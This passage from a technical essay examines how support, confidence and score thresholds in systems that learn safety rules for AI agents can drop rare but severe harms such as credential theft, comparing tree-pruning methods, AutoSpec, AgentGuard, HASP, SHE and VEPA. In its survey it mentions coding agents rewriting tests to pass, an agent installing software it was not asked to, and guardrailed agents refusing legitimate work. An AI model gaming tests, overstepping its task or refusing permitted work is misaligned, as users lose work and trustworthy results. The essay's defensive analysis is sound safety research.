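In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. Later comparisons are less favourable to VIPER. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two methods performed about equally well at the same tree size on the original Atari version of Pong. They suggest that their result may differ because of less accurate Q values, more flexible splits, or limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that DAgger did best on simulated robots and its weighted version did best on Atari games. All of these studies measured average reward, so they don't show how well the weighting protects against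 rare harms.

Applied to the example log, the weighting would increase the credential sessions to about 60% of the resampled data, enough to pass any ordinary minimum leaf size. But the extra sessions would be copies of the same 8, so they would add no new evidence about how dangerous the pattern is. The weighting also gives no weight to states that never appear in the data.

VIPER also uses Q values to estimate how bad each mistake would be. Many reinforcement-learning systems don't calculate them, so *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) substitutes the gap between the network's scores for its top two actions. That gap measures how strongly the network prefers an action, which may differ from how much harm the alternative would do. For a log labelled only "harmful" or "harmless", someone would have to supply the severity of each mistake.

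Some newer methods apply the idea more directly. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a tree that decides when a busy language-model service should lower the quality of its answers. The tree's error in each state is the state's frequency multiplied by the value lost through the tree's choice. A state that is a thousand times rarer than another therefore counts equally if a mistake there loses a thousand times as much value. *SPOT* (2025) proposes optimising the tree directly for reward instead of training it to imitate a network. A small tree then doesn't use up its branches copying unimportant choices, but a rare harm still has little influence on the average reward unless its penalty is large enough.

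A tree can score perfectly in testing and still be unsafe. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in testing. A program that checks logical formulas then found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. They repaired the tree by adding a node at the top, and a second check proved that the repaired tree never loses.

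### Safe pruning

Safe pruning uses such a proof from the start. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, begin with a strategy that lists every provably safe action in each state. They call a strategy permissive if it often allows several actions. In one of their examples, a car must follow the car in front as closely as possible while keeping a safe distance. In a given state, the strategy may allow the car to slow down, keep its speed or accelerate.

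A decision tree groups these states into leaves. Ordinary tree learning would allow an action in a leaf if most of the states there allow it. In a leaf with 10 states, an action that is safe in 8 would pass, although it is unsafe in the other 2. Ashok and colleagues therefore keep only the actions that every state in the leaf allows. Each round of safe pruning then does the following:

1. Find every split that leads to two leaves.
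2. List the actions that both leaves allow.
3. If there is at least one, replace the split with a single leaf that allows only those actions.
4. If there is none, keep the split.

For example, if one leaf allows only slowing down and its neighbour allows slowing down or keeping speed, the merged leaf allows only slowing down. If the neighbour allowed only speeding up, the two leaves would stay separate. The number of states in each leaf doesn't matter, so a single rare state can prevent a merge.

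Pruning worsens performance. For the car, Ashok and colleagues turned a list of almost 6 million entries into a tree with 2,713 nodes. After two rounds of safe pruning and another optimisation of the strategy, the tree had 1,267 nodes, but the total distance to the car in front, which they wanted to minimise, rose from 2,627 to 4,240. When they also stopped the learner from splitting groups of fewer than 20 states, the tree had 1,131 nodes and the distance rose to 14,039. All of these trees were safe.

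This guarantee depends on a model of the system and a proven list of safe actions. A log of past sessions contains neither, since an action that caused no harm in one session may still be unsafe. The logic can still be useful for mined rules. Suppose blocking is always safe and allowing is safe except after the credential pattern. If a learner merged the credential leaf with its neighbour, "block" would be the only action safe for both, and the agent would stop in all 198,000 sessions that the two leaves cover. An engineer would notice that immediately, whereas ordinary pruning would silently let the credential sessions through.

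*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an even stricter rule for merging. The tool produces a shield, a strategy that blocks unsafe actions, and merges neighbouring regions only if they allow exactly the same actions, so the smaller tree behaves exactly like the original shield. But the tool builds that shield from simulations, which Brorholt and colleagues warn may miss unusual cases. A danger that never appeared in the simulations is already missing before pruning starts. Users can reduce this risk by running more simulations.

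### Pruning within a proven limit

*dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) allows cuts that make a policy worse, up to a limit, ε, that the user sets. The tool tries replacing each split that leads to two leaves with a single leaf. A model checker calculates the exact performance of every resulting tree, and the tool keeps the cut that reduces performance least. It stops when every further cut would take the total loss above ε.

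This corrects a weakness of pruning by visit count. Kinská and colleagues rebuilt an older method that weights states by how often they occur in simulations, and found that its trees sometimes lost more than ε. Their own tool can also weight states by the difference in value between the best and worst actions, much as VIPER does, and gives every state at least a small weight.

But ε is itself a threshold. In one example, a robot has to reach a repair site on a slope without sliding into obstacles. The tool's predecessor produces an exact tree with 33 nodes. With ε at 0.001, the tree needs only five nodes, but the robot takes a route on which it may slide into an obstacle. In another example, two stations share a communication line and should deliver their messages as quickly as possible. The tree has a branch for handling collisions between messages when ε is 0.000001, but not when it is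 0.01.

If performance means the probability of avoiding harm, an ε of 0.001 permits one additional harmful run in every 1,000. Harm from the credential pattern occurs in 0.00003 of the sessions in the example log, so a tree could ignore the pattern and stay well within the limit. To prevent this, the user would have to set ε below 0.00003 or use a performance measure that includes severity.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) leaves the safety mechanism, called a shield, unpruned and uses small decision trees only to explain it. One tree sorts states by risk, and others show which actions the shield allows in the current situation and why. Simplifying the explanation therefore can't remove a protection. The shield still depends on a threshold, though. It normally blocks an action only if the probability of a safety violation exceeds a value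 the user has chosen, regardless of how much damage the violation would do.

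## Thresholds in systems that learn safety rules for AI agents

Most systems that learn safety rules for AI agents don't require the user to set a minimum support or confidence. They still discard candidate rules that are too rare or too unreliable, but the threshold may be part of the score that ranks candidates, the step that merges similar failures, or the test that a change must pass. Of six systems published in 2026, only two have a stated minimum number of cases.

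### The threshold inside an F1 score

AutoSpec, the system with which Ma and colleagues revise expert-written safety rules, learns from 291 labelled traces. Of these, 191 come from agents running Python code and 100 from simulated household robots, and 143 of the 291 are unsafe. AutoSpec works in rounds:

1. Run the current rules on the labelled traces and collect the missed harms and wrong blocks.
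2. Search for the simplest combination of conditions that holds in every missed harm and in no wrong block. The search uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples.
3. Turn those conditions into candidate edits, such as an exception to an existing rule or a new branch, which is a further combination of conditions to block.
4. Score each candidate rule set on the labelled traces, and adopt the best one if it beats the current rules.

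The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked traces that were harmful, so it is the confidence of the whole rule set. Recall is the share of harmful traces that the rules block. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as:

F1 = 2 × caught harms / (2 × caught harms + wrong blocks + missed harms)

This formula contains a minimum confidence. Suppose a new branch catches *a* harms that the current rules miss and adds *b* wrong blocks. The top of the fraction grows by 2a. The bottom grows by a + b, because the 2a extra caught harms come with *a* fewer missed ones. F1 therefore rises only if 2a / (a + b) is greater than the current F1, or:

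a / (a + b) > F1 / 2

The left side is the branch's precision on traces that no other rule blocks. If F1 is 0.5, a new branch needs a precision above 25%. If F1 is 0.98, it needs more than 49%, or nearly one harmful trace blocked for every safe one. Nobody sets this threshold directly. It depends on the current F1, so it rises as the rules improve.

Severity does not affect whether AutoSpec accepts a branch. Suppose that, at an F1 of 0.98, a branch would stop four credential thefts and six harmless sessions. Its precision is 40%, so AutoSpec would reject it, even though, in the example log's units, the branch would prevent 40,000 units of harm and cause only 1.2 through wrong blocks.

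If two candidates have the same F1, AutoSpec picks the one with higher precision. At equal F1, higher precision means lower recall, so this tie-break results in fewer wrong blocks but more missed harms.

An engineer who considers missed harms worse than false alarms could use Fβ, a version of the score that weights recall β times as heavily as precision. The same derivation gives a minimum precision of Fβ / (1 + β²). With β = 2 and a score of 0.98, that is about 20%. But this score also counts every harm equally.

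F1 doesn't impose a minimum support. In an example Ma and colleagues use to explain AutoSpec, the rules have a precision of 75% and miss one of ten unsafe traces, a script that reads credentials and sends them to an outside host. AutoSpec adds a branch to catch that one trace. If the branch had also stopped two harmless traces, its precision would have been 33%, too low to raise F1 above its existing value of about 0.82.

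In the example log, the credential rule has the lowest F1 of the three rules when each is used alone, at 0.029, compared with 0.033 for test editing and 0.25 for file deletion. A learner that added one rule per round would start with file deletion. The minimum precision would then be 12.5%, so the credential rule would pass in the second round and the test-editing rule would fail. The credential rule covers 99% of the harm, but adding it would raise F1 only from 0.250 to 0.254, and a learner limited to one round would leave it out.

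AutoSpec also stops once F1 reaches a target, which Ma and colleagues set at 0.95. A rule set that never blocks a harmless session can reach that target while missing 38 of 400 harmful sessions, and those 38 could include all six credential sessions. The unsafe code traces cover 25 categories of risk, with at most four traces in each. A rule set could miss eight of the 91 traces, including every trace in two categories, and still score 0.954.

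Ma and colleagues compared AutoSpec with the original expert rules, a language model that classifies traces, and two simpler ways of searching for edits:

| Method | Code: F1 | Code: wrong blocks | Code: missed harms | Robots: F1 | Robots: wrong blocks | Robots: missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 31 | 1 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0 | 12 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 |
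| AutoSpec without logic learning | 0.480 | 0 | 26 | 0.667 | 0 | 26 |
| Random search | 0.692 | 32 | 1 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 | 0 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

AutoSpec has the best F1 in both settings. For code, though, the version without logic learning removed all 31 wrong blocks but missed 25 more harms, so automatic revision can leave an agent less protected than it was under the original rules.

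Some of these figures are inconsistent. For code, the other methods' results imply 38 unsafe test traces, but AutoSpec's imply 48. With 38, AutoSpec's F1 would be 0.974. The robot results cover all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, although Ma and colleagues describe the test traces as separate from those used for learning. Their other test, in which AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the tasks and they checked them on the rest, is a better guide to new cases. In that test, F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, and the rules missed 8% and 11% of the harmful traces, respectively.

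An F1 score, or the minimum precision it implies, can't be carried over from a balanced test set to a deployment log. About half of AutoSpec's traces are unsafe, so a pattern equally common in safe and unsafe traces has a precision of about 49%. On this data, the minimum precision at an F1 of 0.98 therefore requires little more than a lift above 1. F1 also falls when harm is rarer. A rule set that caught every harm and blocked 2% of harmless sessions would score about 0.99 on AutoSpec's mix of traces but 0.17 on the example log, where the minimum precision for a new branch would be about 8%.

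### Merging failures into general rules

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) learns rules from failures alone. Its data are 642 documented failures of coding agents, such as rewriting a test so that it passes. Dai and Wang built the rules from 461 of these failures, which came from 282 tasks, and kept another 100 tasks for testing.

Each of the 461 failures becomes a candidate rule with five parts: when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and which stage of the work it covers. AgentGuard then merges the candidates into 15 guardrails, an average of 31 failures each. Dai and Wang state no minimum number of failures per guardrail, so a guardrail could in principle rest on a single failure. The system can't apply a confidence threshold because it has no harmless traces to count.

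Merging is the first of two other steps that can still remove a rare danger. Two rules count as duplicates if they prohibit the same action under compatible conditions and prescribe the same response. A general rule absorbs a specific one only if it covers the same cases without restricting more legitimate work. If the learner follows these criteria exactly, every failure remains covered, but the merged rule may be worded too generally for the agent to recognise a particular danger.

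If the credential pattern had been one of the 461 failures, it might have fallen under the guardrail for version control and remote actions. Dai and Wang summarise that guardrail as an instruction to verify the target and authority, preserve the user's changes, and inspect the result. An agent could follow that instruction and still send credentials to a host it considers legitimate. The full guardrails are more detailed than their summaries, and each is linked to the failures it is based on, so a reviewer can check what happened to a particular case.

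The second step removes rules that fail any of four criteria. One criterion is that a rule must not interfere with legitimate work. Read literally, this sets a minimum confidence of 100%, so it would remove a rule that prevented a catastrophe but sometimes delayed a routine task.

Dai and Wang ran each test task in Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, three times with the guardrails and three times without. Every task contained one step designed to provoke a failure, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

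| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Provoking step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task completed correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The guardrails clearly helped overall, though the drop in completed legitimate work may be due to chance. The refusals are one kind of wrong block, and learning only from failures may have contributed to them. The reviewers could also see which runs had guardrails, and this may have influenced their judgments.

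With guardrails, the agent still behaved abnormally in 36 of the 100 tasks, including 33 where it had also done so without them. Merging may have weakened some rules, but the agent may also have ignored clear ones, because AgentGuard only adds instructions to the agent's prompt and can't stop an action. Testing the agent with the unmerged candidate rules would help distinguish these explanations. The abnormal-run rate also counts an unnecessary file edit the same as a destructive command, so it doesn't show whether the remaining failures were mild.

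### Stated minimum counts

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) uses explicit support and confidence thresholds. It describes trained control policies with rules of the form "in this situation, take this action". It admits a rule if the log contains at least 8 cases of the policy taking that action in that situation, and if those cases make up at least 70% of all cases in that situation. The rules describe behaviour rather than harm, but the admission test is the same as for a mined safety rule.

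Liu combined the rules of several policies into one controller. If no rule covered a situation, the controller used a fallback based on the original neural networks. In an early trial with a minimum confidence of 90%, so few rules passed that the controller used the fallback for every decision. In the main study, with a minimum of 70%, rules covered 98.3% of decisions in one task and 95.7% in the other. The early trial used two policies and the main study used eight, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

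A threshold that looks somewhat stricter can therefore leave a system with no working rules. The problem was visible in Liu's controller because it recorded every use of the fallback. A safety filter that allows whatever no rule forbids would give no such signal.

The evidence is limited to two simple simulations, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part arm. Liu tried only two confidence settings and calls the choice exploratory.

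The same study shows how much confidence depends on the behaviour in the log. While learning, the policies sometimes tried actions at random. When Liu replaced the logged actions with those each trained policy would choose in the same situations, the number of rules rose from 921 to 1,218 for the pole and from 1,694 to 2,434 for the arm.

For the arm, the policies' rules often disagreed, and the controller followed the one with the highest confidence. With the original log, this gave an average score of −443, where −500 is the worst possible. Choosing among the rules at random did better, at −187. With the relabelled log, following the highest-confidence rule scored −142, while choosing at random scored −234. A safety team could face a similar problem if it mined rules from an older model's logs and applied them to a newer model.

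Rules can also produce their own supporting evidence. In another experiment, Liu let the rules restrict what the policies could do during training and regularly updated the rules from the resulting log. On average, 68% of the observations supporting the final rules came from steps where the rules had forced the action. The updates never withdrew a rule for any of the eight policies. Similarly, when a safety rule blocks sessions, we can't tell from later logs whether those sessions would have ended in harm.

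*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, a system that turns repeated failures into small programs that change an agent's next action or add a warning to its context. In its full version, HASP groups similar failures, drops groups with fewer than three failures, and writes programs for the most frequent groups first, up to five per round. A language model then scores each program. A program for a known type of failure needs a score of 0.60, but one for a new type needs 0.75, because a weak new category makes it harder to select the right program for every later question.

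HASP's tasks are web search, mathematics and coding, where one wrong answer usually does about as much harm as another, so it makes sense to start with the most frequent failures. For safety, that order puts common nuisances ahead of rare disasters, and the higher score required for new categories makes it harder still to add a rule for a danger that nobody has seen before. In the example log, the credential pattern's six harmful sessions would pass a minimum of three, but not if they were spread evenly over four quarterly logs.

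HASP's results also strongly support filtering. Average accuracy in web search was 59.3% with no new programs. Adding programs that passed both an automatic code check and the model's review raised it to 60.3%, while adding unfiltered programs lowered it to 36.3%. The harm from bad programs was much larger than the gain from good ones, so anyone who removes a minimum count to protect rare cases needs another way to keep out bad rules.

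The description of HASP is unclear about which filters its best-performing version used. According to an appendix, that version used a mode that skips grouping and review and instead samples 20 failures. Sampling also acts as a frequency threshold, since it tends to miss rare failures. A random sample of 20 from the 400 harmful sessions in the example log would have a 73% chance of containing no credential session.

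### Tests that a change must pass

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) revises the software around an agent, including its instructions, safety rules and tool permissions. In each round, a language model examines failed runs and proposes a set of edits. SHE keeps the set only if the system's overall safety score rises and its score for useful work doesn't fall.

This test has no minimum count, and one failure can lead to a new rule. In one case, a user asked an agent to download the best note-taking app, and the agent tried to install one itself. SHE learned to allow recommendations but block installation.

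The test tasks limit which safety edits SHE can accept. SHE learns from 15 tasks, each run twice under normal conditions and twice under each of five kinds of attack, for a total of 180 runs. An edit against a danger that appears in none of these runs can't raise the safety score, so SHE would reject it even if it had no downside.

SHE also rejects edits if usefulness falls even slightly, however much safety improves, and with so few tasks, random variation could cause such a fall. It accepts or rejects all the edits in a round together, so a good rule against a severe harm can be rejected because of a poor edit in the same round. The model then receives the rejected edits and the reasons for rejection, and may propose the good rule again.

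On 185 tasks that it hadn't learned from, SHE reduced the average success rate of attacks from 8.6% to 5.5%. The rate for an agent without defences was 34.6%. Useful performance under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%, and unsafe behaviour without any attack fell from 25.7% to 19.8%. These averages don't show how SHE affects dangers that are rare in the benchmark.

*VEPA* describes a system that tests each rule on its own evidence. After a program has checked that no two rules contradict each other, the system counts how many labelled cases each rule decided correctly and how many it decided incorrectly. It uses these counts to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the rule's error rate. The rule takes effect only if this estimate is below a limit.

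This test imposes a minimum count even though nobody sets one, because the upper bound on the error rate is high when there are few cases. Suppose the calculation starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, uses a 95% upper bound, and has a limit of 10%. A rule that has never been wrong then needs 28 correct cases to pass. The credential rule, with six correct and two wrong, has an upper bound of 55%. More data of the same kind would bring this down towards 25%, the share of harmless sessions, so the rule would never meet the 10% limit.

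Three features make this threshold less damaging than the one in Apriori. A rule that fails the threshold stays on file, where auditors can see it, and the system continues to collect evidence about it. Rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them have separate limits, so an operator can accept more errors from refusals. In one version of the system, a language model judges any event that no active rule covers. By the end of the main tests, active rules covered 80% to 89% of events, depending on the benchmark.

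Removing the evidence test lowered F1 by only 0.03, compared with 0.13 for removing the check for contradictions and invalid rules. Because F1 counts all errors equally, these results can't show whether the test delayed a rule against a severe harm.

None of the six systems weighs a candidate rule by how bad the harm would be:

| System | Explicit threshold | Implicit threshold | Does severity enter? |
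|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | Stops at an F1 of 0.95 | A new branch needs a precision above half the current F1 | No |
| AgentGuard | No minimum count | Rules must not interfere with legitimate work, and specific rules may merge into general ones | No |
| Liu's combined controller | 8 cases and 70% confidence | Confidence depends on how much the logged policies explored | No, the rules don't concern harm |
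| HASP | 3 failures per group, and a review score of 0.60 or 0.75 | The most frequent groups come first, with up to five programs per round | No |
| SHE | Safety must rise and useful work must not fall | The danger must appear in runs of the 15 learning tasks | Not in the acceptance rule |
| VEPA | A limit on the upper estimate of a rule's error rate | Enough consistent cases to bring the estimate below the limit | Only indirectly, through separate limits for allowing and refusing |

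## What a handful of cases can and cannot show

The best argument for requiring a minimum number of cases is that rules learned from few examples are often wrong. Anyone who lowers a threshold to catch rare dangers has to address this. But the number of harmful cases is a poor measure of evidence on its own. In the example log, six harmful sessions out of eight are strong evidence of danger, while 50 out of 25,000 are no evidence of it, because that is the base rate.

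### Small disjuncts

A set of safety rules is a logical disjunction, because the system blocks a session if the session meets at least one rule. Machine-learning researchers therefore call each rule, or each leaf of a decision tree, a disjunct. A disjunct's size is the number of training cases it classifies correctly.

Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) found in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* that small disjuncts cause far more than their share of errors. Weiss's summary of this research, *Small Disjuncts*, gives their figures for a decision tree trained on chess endgames. Disjuncts of size five or less covered 12% of the cases but caused 57% of the errors, so their predictions were almost ten times as likely to be wrong as those of larger disjuncts.

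Removing the small disjuncts didn't help, because the larger ones then misclassified the same cases more often. Holte and colleagues also tried making the small disjuncts as specific as possible by adding every condition their training cases shared. These versions were more reliable but covered fewer cases, and the overall error rate hardly changed.

*A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts* (Weiss and Hirsh, 2000) extended the evidence to 30 datasets. In one, disjuncts of size four or less produced 73% of the errors but only 5.1% of the correct answers. In ten datasets, the smallest disjuncts together produced more than half of the errors but only a tenth of the correct answers. In others, the errors were spread almost evenly.

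Pruning lowered the average error rate from 18.4% to 17.5%. Weiss and Hirsh calculated that it would have fallen to 15.2% if the smallest disjuncts, covering a tenth of the training cases, had been as accurate as the rest. Pruning also made the most reliable part of the tree less precise. When Weiss and Hirsh used only the larger disjuncts, and so left some cases unclassified, the unpruned trees were more precise than the pruned ones until they had to cover about 80% of the cases.

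Other researchers looked for ways to keep small rules. Ali and Pazzani gave each rule a reliability score, so that weak rules had less influence. Ting used small rules only to identify difficult cases, which a second program classified by comparing them with similar training cases. Ting's method did better in nine domains and slightly worse in three, but Weiss points out that Ting reported results only for the definitions of "small" that worked best. Quinlan found that a small rule's accuracy on the training cases is especially misleading when the rule predicts the rarer outcome, as every safety rule does.

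These error rates are averages, so they justify suspicion of small rules in general. They can't settle whether a particular small rule is wrong.

### Coincidences in a large search

The more patterns a learner searches, the more likely it is to accept a coincidence. If a statistical test accepts 5% of coincidences, the chance that it accepts at least one of *n* independent coincidences is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 99.4% for 100 patterns. Webb (2006), in *Discovering significant rules*, notes that a search of supermarket data may cover 10²² possible rules. If all of them were coincidences, such a test could accept 5 × 10²⁰.

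Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, demonstrated the problem using 100 datasets, each with 10,000 records and 100 yes/no variables set at random. A search for the 1,000 strongest rules found 1,000 in every dataset, even when each rule had to pass an ordinary significance test. Some rules had a confidence of 62%, although the true probability was 50%.

Each of these false rules had at least 320 supporting records, so a minimum support of 50 would have kept them all. A support threshold therefore offers little protection against false rules whose conditions are common.

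A minimum support threshold can also hide real patterns. In data on insurance customers, Webb set a minimum support of 5,612 out of 5,822 records. The software found more than 100,000 rules, of which at most 78 passed any of the corrected tests. When Webb had it search for significant rules instead, it found more than 155,000 before he stopped the search.

Adding a confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) cites a dataset on forest vegetation in which the top 197,183,686 rules selected by support and confidence were all negative associations, meaning the outcome was less likely when the condition held, as with tea and coffee in the hypothetical grocery.

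### Rare patterns with strong evidence

If the credential pattern had nothing to do with harm, each of its eight sessions would have a 0.2% chance of being harmful. There are 28 ways to choose six sessions out of eight, so the probability of six or more harmful sessions is approximately:

28 × 0.002⁶ × 0.998² ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵

That is about 2 in 10¹⁵. The simplest way to allow for a search through many patterns is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies this probability by the number of patterns considered. There are roughly a billion ways to combine four conditions out of 400, and correcting for that many patterns raises the probability to only about 2 in a million, far below the usual limit of 5%.

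By contrast, one harmful session out of one has a probability of 0.2%, which stays within the 5% limit only if the search covers no more than 25 patterns. A search easily exceeds that, since a single session can contain a million combinations of conditions.

| Harmful sessions with the pattern | Probability by chance | Most patterns the search can cover | Exact 95% interval for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
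| 1 of 1 | 0.002 | 25 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 of 2 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,500 | 16% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.25 million | 29% to 100% |
| 4 of 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.1 billion | 40% to 100% |
| 6 of 8 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 28 trillion | 35% to 97% |

The last column gives the range of true confidence values reasonably compatible with each rule's count. For the credential pattern, the range is 35% to 97%, compared with about 13% to 17% for file deletion. The credential rule's confidence is therefore very uncertain, but even 35% is 175 times the base rate. Whether that justifies blocking depends on how serious each kind of error is.

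These intervals are valid only if the engineer chose the pattern before looking at the log. If the pattern came from a search through a billion patterns, the same correction reduces the lower bound from 35% to about 1%, which is still five times the base rate. If it was on a list of 100 suspicious patterns a security team wrote in advance, the lower bound is about 15%. Writing down known dangers before mining therefore makes a few cases more informative.

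An engineer can also keep a rule supported by few sessions but lower its estimated confidence, for example by adding imaginary sessions in which harm occurs at the base rate. Adding eight lowers the estimate for the credential rule from 75% to 38%, and for a rule with one harmful session out of one from 100% to 11%. The estimate for the file deletion rule stays at 15%. Webb notes that such methods are effective against overestimates but don't adjust for how many patterns the learner searched.

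### Significance tests in place of a support threshold

Webb proposed testing the evidence for each rule directly, with a correction for the size of the search. For safety rules, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate how many patterns the search could cover. With 200 conditions and up to four per rule, there are about 66 million.
2. Divide 5% by that number. Here, this gives a limit of 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.
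3. Test whether harm is more common with the pattern than without it.
4. Remove each condition in turn, and test whether the full rule is more reliable than the shorter one.
5. Keep the rule only if every test gives a probability below the limit.

The count in step 1 has to include patterns that the software discards before testing. Webb criticises an earlier system for leaving these out. Only the strongest-looking patterns reach the test, so counting them alone understates the risk of coincidence.

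For steps 3 and 4, Webb uses Fisher's exact test, which remains reliable when there are few cases. In the example log, 4,000 sessions read credentials and six of those were harmful. If contacting an outside host made no difference, the probability that all six would be among the eight sessions that also contacted one is about 5 in 10¹⁸. The same test for the other condition, reading credentials, gives an even smaller probability, so the credential rule passes.

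Step 4 also removes irrelevant conditions. Suppose two of the eight sessions took place on a Tuesday and both were harmful. Adding "on a Tuesday" would raise the rule's confidence from 75% to 100%. But two sessions picked at random from the eight have a 54% chance of both being harmful, so the longer rule fails.

The method can also supply a minimum support. Webb's software checks whether a rule would pass if it had the same support but a confidence of 100%. If not, no narrower version can pass either, so the software can skip those versions. With a limit of 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, three harmful sessions out of three are too few but four out of four are enough, so the statistics justify a minimum support of 4 in this search, rather than 50.

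Webb's other method splits the log in two. The software looks for rules in one half and tests them on the other, the holdout, correcting only for the number of rules it found. This works with any mining software, but it leaves fewer cases for testing rare patterns. If the first half produced 1,000 candidates, the credential rule would need at least two harmful sessions in the holdout to pass. A random split has an 11% chance of putting fewer than two of the six there.

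Both methods rejected every false rule in Webb's noise experiment, but neither limits the number of real patterns it misses, which is a serious weakness for safety. In another experiment, Webb created data with 83 real rules, based on four conditions that together raised the probability of an outcome from 48% to 80%. One version of the holdout method found about three of them with 4,000 records and 82 with 64,000. In *Layered Critical Values*, Webb (2008) found more real patterns by setting different cutoffs for different parts of the search, while still controlling the overall risk of false ones. But a danger can still fail the test because there are too few cases.

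A statistically significant result can also be unimportant. Suppose a log has 20 million sessions and 5 million of them meet some condition. If 10,500 of those 5 million are harmful when 10,000 would be expected from the base rate, the probability of seeing at least that many by chance is about 3 in 10 million. But the risk of harm is only 0.21% under the condition, compared with a base rate of 0.2%. A significance test can replace a support threshold, but someone still has to decide how much confidence justifies a block.

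### Harms that never appeared

A log also provides some evidence about harms it doesn't contain. If a harm has probability *p* in each of *n* independent sessions, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided *n* is above 30.

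For the 200,000 sessions in the example log, the bound is 1.5 in 100,000. At that rate, a harm as severe as credential theft would cause 0.15 units of harm per session, half as much as all the harm in the log. The bound assumes that reviewers would have recognised the harm if it had occurred.

The risk of rare patterns with no recorded harm is even less certain. If a pattern appeared in eight sessions and all were harmless, the exact upper bound on its probability of harm is 31%. No miner would generate a rule against it, but eight harmless sessions are far from enough to show that it is safe.

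The bound is a worst case, so it is a poor estimate. An operator who assumed a probability of 1.5 in 100,000 for each of 100 harms that had never occurred would expect 300 incidents in a log that contains none. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds this pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what experts know and using the whole range of plausible probabilities, because a deliberately cautious figure may lead to worse decisions later.

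### How many independent cases there are

A recent system for automated decisions shows how much data a strict guarantee requires. Ding, Yang and Liu, in *ThinkJev* (October 2026), let a language model answer a multiple-choice question immediately if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise make it reason first. They choose the threshold on labelled questions so that, with 95% certainty, the error rate of the immediate answers stays below a target. Even if the model makes no mistakes on those questions, the number it needs is:

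n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − target error rate)

This is the rule of three in reverse. A 10% target requires 29 correct answers, a 5% target requires 59, and a 1% target requires 299. At the 1% target, three of the four models that Ding and colleagues tested were not allowed to answer any question immediately.

Ding and colleagues count groups of questions rather than single questions. They treat variants of one template as one case because a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too. Similarly, if one faulty script caused all six credential thefts in an agent log, the log contains one independent harmful case instead of six. With the two harmless sessions, that makes one harmful case out of three, which would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. This result would remain significant after correction for only eight patterns, compared with 28 trillion when the thefts were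 counted separately.

An engineer should therefore check how many different users, tasks and scripts the sessions came from before relying on any of these calculations.

### Wrong labels

When harm is rare, many of the sessions labeled harmful can actually be safe, even if reviewers are careful. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of safe sessions as harmful. With almost 200,000 safe sessions, they would produce about 200 false labels, half of the 400 harmful labels in the log.

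If such errors were random, they would be spread across the whole log. About 193,000 sessions fit none of the three patterns, so about 193 of them would be falsely labelled harmful, but in the example log only four are labelled harmful at all. If half of the labels are false, the errors must be concentrated in particular patterns. For instance, reviewers may have marked file deletions as harmful when the user had asked for them.

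Random errors are also unlikely to explain the credential rule. At an error rate of 0.1%, the probability that reviewers would wrongly mark six or more of eight safe sessions is about 3 in 10¹⁷. But random errors can create many small rules. When Weiss and Hirsh replaced 10% of the training labels at random, the average disjunct size in the datasets with the lowest error rates fell to a ninth of its original value.

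Systematic errors are more dangerous because they look like real patterns. Suppose a language model labels the sessions and marks every transfer to the company's own backup server as credential theft. If six of the eight credential sessions were such transfers, all six harmful labels would be false. The significance test would still give 2 in 10¹⁵, because it assumes that labels are independent when the pattern is harmless. A larger log would make the false rule look even more certain.

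Danyluk and Provost trained a program to diagnose faults in a telephone network. They needed small disjuncts, which are rules that each cover few training cases, to reach high accuracy. But Weiss reports that errors in their data were often systematic, which made false regularities hard to distinguish from real ones.

People can at least check the labels for rare patterns by hand. Someone can read all eight credential sessions, including the two marked harmless, and find out where the data went. Doing the same for file deletion would mean reading 2,000 sessions.

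## The judgment about harms inside a threshold, and how to set one openly

Statistics can estimate how likely a pattern is to lead to harm, but not how likely harm must be before a system should block the pattern. That cutoff depends on how bad it is to miss a harm and how bad it is to stop legitimate work. A confidence threshold therefore contains a judgment about harms, even if the person who set it didn't realize it.

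### The argument from inductive risk

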